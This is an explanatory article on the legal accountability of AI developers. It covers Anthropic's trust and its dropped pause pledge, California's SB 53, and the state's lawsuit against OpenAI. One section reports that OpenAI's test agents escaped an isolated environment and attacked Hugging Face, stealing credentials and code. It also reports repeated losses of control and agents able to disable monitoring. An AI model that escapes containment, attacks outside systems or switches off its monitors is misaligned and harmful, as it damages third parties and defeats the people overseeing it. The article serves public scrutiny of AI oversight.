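Anthropic has been a PBC without a parent charity, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. It tried to protect its purpose with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed this power to grow in stages until the trustees could choose a majority of the board.

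Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from an early release. In this respect, they are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, which owns OpenAI stock worth well over $100 billion and shares most of its directors with the company. But trustees who only elect directors cannot stop the release of a particular model themselves. They would have to rely on the board, or replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time.

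Outsiders have less power to protect Anthropic's arrangement. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who helped design it, explained in 2023 that it is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue. They wrote that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Large majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

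An attorney general could try to argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable. This would be hard to argue because the trustees must help Anthropic balance its public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and a charitable trust cannot serve private investors in that way. If the trustees neglected their duties, the parties best placed to sue would be the company they were supposed to oversee and the investors who might profit from the neglect.

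### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. In February 2026 it removed the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A critic looking for someone to sue over this would have roughly these options:

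| Possible plaintiff | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders with 2 percent | The board failed to balance profit against the public benefit | The lenient standard in section 365 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board abandoned the company's purpose | The trustees' real power is to elect directors |
| Attorney general, under charity law | None | Anthropic was never a charity |
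| Attorney general, under consumer law | The pledge misled customers | Anthropic changed it openly |
| Employee who joined because of the pledge | Anthropic broke a promise to staff | A company can normally change its policies |
| Safety group or member of the public | None | Directors owe the public no duty under section 365 |

The stockholders have the clearest right to sue but would probably lose. Anthropic could argue that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the public would be no safer. Many people disagree, but a reasonable person could accept the argument. The stockholders would also struggle to show a loss, because the company would probably be worth more if it didn't pause.

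Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object but had no veto. If they thought the change betrayed Anthropic's purpose, they could elect directors who would restore the pledge, without filing a lawsuit.

An attorney general would have a better case if Anthropic had trained a model in breach of the pledge while still advertising it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law would apply here only if the pledge was part of the framework Anthropic published under it.

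OpenAI's stricter October 2025 terms would have made the same change easier to challenge, but they would not have forbidden it. Bonta could have asked whether the board had considered only the mission. He would have had a claim if the board's minutes showed that directors were worried about losing customers, but probably not if the directors had given Anthropic's reason, that a pause by one company helps its less careful rivals.

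SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less, since a lawyer would advise keeping a promise narrow if breaking it carries a penalty. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of capability, and would work with outside testers. The newer one leaves out the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI still has the older framework, but SB 53 may not directly penalize breaking it.

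### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over a weekend, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain's review, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber tests three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

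It is unclear whether any of this broke the October 2025 terms. The mission-only rule applies to directors and members of the safety committee. If an engineer decided to continue a test and no director heard about it, nobody bound by the rule made the decision. The narrower framework that OpenAI published under SB 53 might not apply either, since it largely covers models used outside the company and these agents were running inside OpenAI.

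A better complaint would be that the board failed to monitor serious risks. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, and they can't ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety.

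A stockholder could bring a similar claim against the PBC's directors, and the 2 percent threshold probably wouldn't apply because the suit would not be about balancing. An employee with a few shares might therefore be able to sue when most safety groups could not. But the employee would be suing on the company's behalf, so he would have to show that the failure harmed OpenAI, and any money won would go to OpenAI. He would also have to explain why the safety committee did not count as a monitoring system. The directors would have a good defense if the committee had met and asked questions, even if it missed the problem. The claim would be much stronger if the committee's members had heard about earlier escapes and done nothing.

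OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to explain this in its first yearly report.

OpenAI also paused some training. In August it held back part of the work on a new model, Astra, because the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it paused training again in the autumn. A pause alone does not show that the committee used its powers. The August pause fits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which managers can apply without an order from the committee. The framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release because OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The agreement does not explicitly require OpenAI to disclose who ordered a pause, so the public cannot easily tell whether the committee is active.

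### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco; Delaware is not a plaintiff.

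The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that AI systems ran amok. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI itself told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents were not attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

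Bonta made one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the October 2025 agreement.

These claims help the state because Bonta doesn't have to prove what any director was thinking, and because the Unfair Competition Law provides for penalties, which the agreement does not. The penalties may be small, however. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each person misled by a safety claim as a separate violation.

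An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, and disgorgement of profits from unsafe testing might too. A judge could write the testing order more precisely than the "safety-first" order Musk wanted, because the complaint describes specific failures, such as unmonitored tests and an environment that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the other companies, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside systems. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California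 Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But OpenAI could still be at fault, and Not For Private Gain considered its incident arguably the most serious.

As a side effect, the suit could lead other developers to investigate less or write less down, because Bonta relies partly on problems that OpenAI reported itself. These include its disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Laws that require companies to report incidents would reduce that temptation, because staying silent would also carry a penalty.

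No court has ruled on the claims. They don't depend on OpenAI having started as a charity, so Bonta could bring similar claims against a developer that never made a promise about its legal form.

### Whether the negotiated terms are enough

The attorneys general achieved much more than Musk's trial did. They kept the nonprofit in control and got a committee with the power to stop a release, while Musk's suit ended without an order. They acted before the restructuring closed, when OpenAI still needed their cooperation, and they didn't have to prove that a charitable trust existed.

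Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony about two delayed models partly counters this criticism. It also supports the case for lawsuits, since the public learned about those delays only because Musk's case went to trial. The agreement gives Bonta regular private meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but the public gets little beyond one report a year.

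The terms also depend heavily on who is elected attorney general in California and Delaware. Bonta's lawsuit shows that he is willing to go to court, and Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy" about doing so. But attorneys general have interests to protect besides safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among Bonta's achievements, and the agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. California fought to keep the company and may hesitate to order it to slow down.

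A later attorney general could neglect the agreement or even end it. Although it has no end date, the attorney general and OpenAI can terminate it by written consent, without asking a judge or telling the public first.
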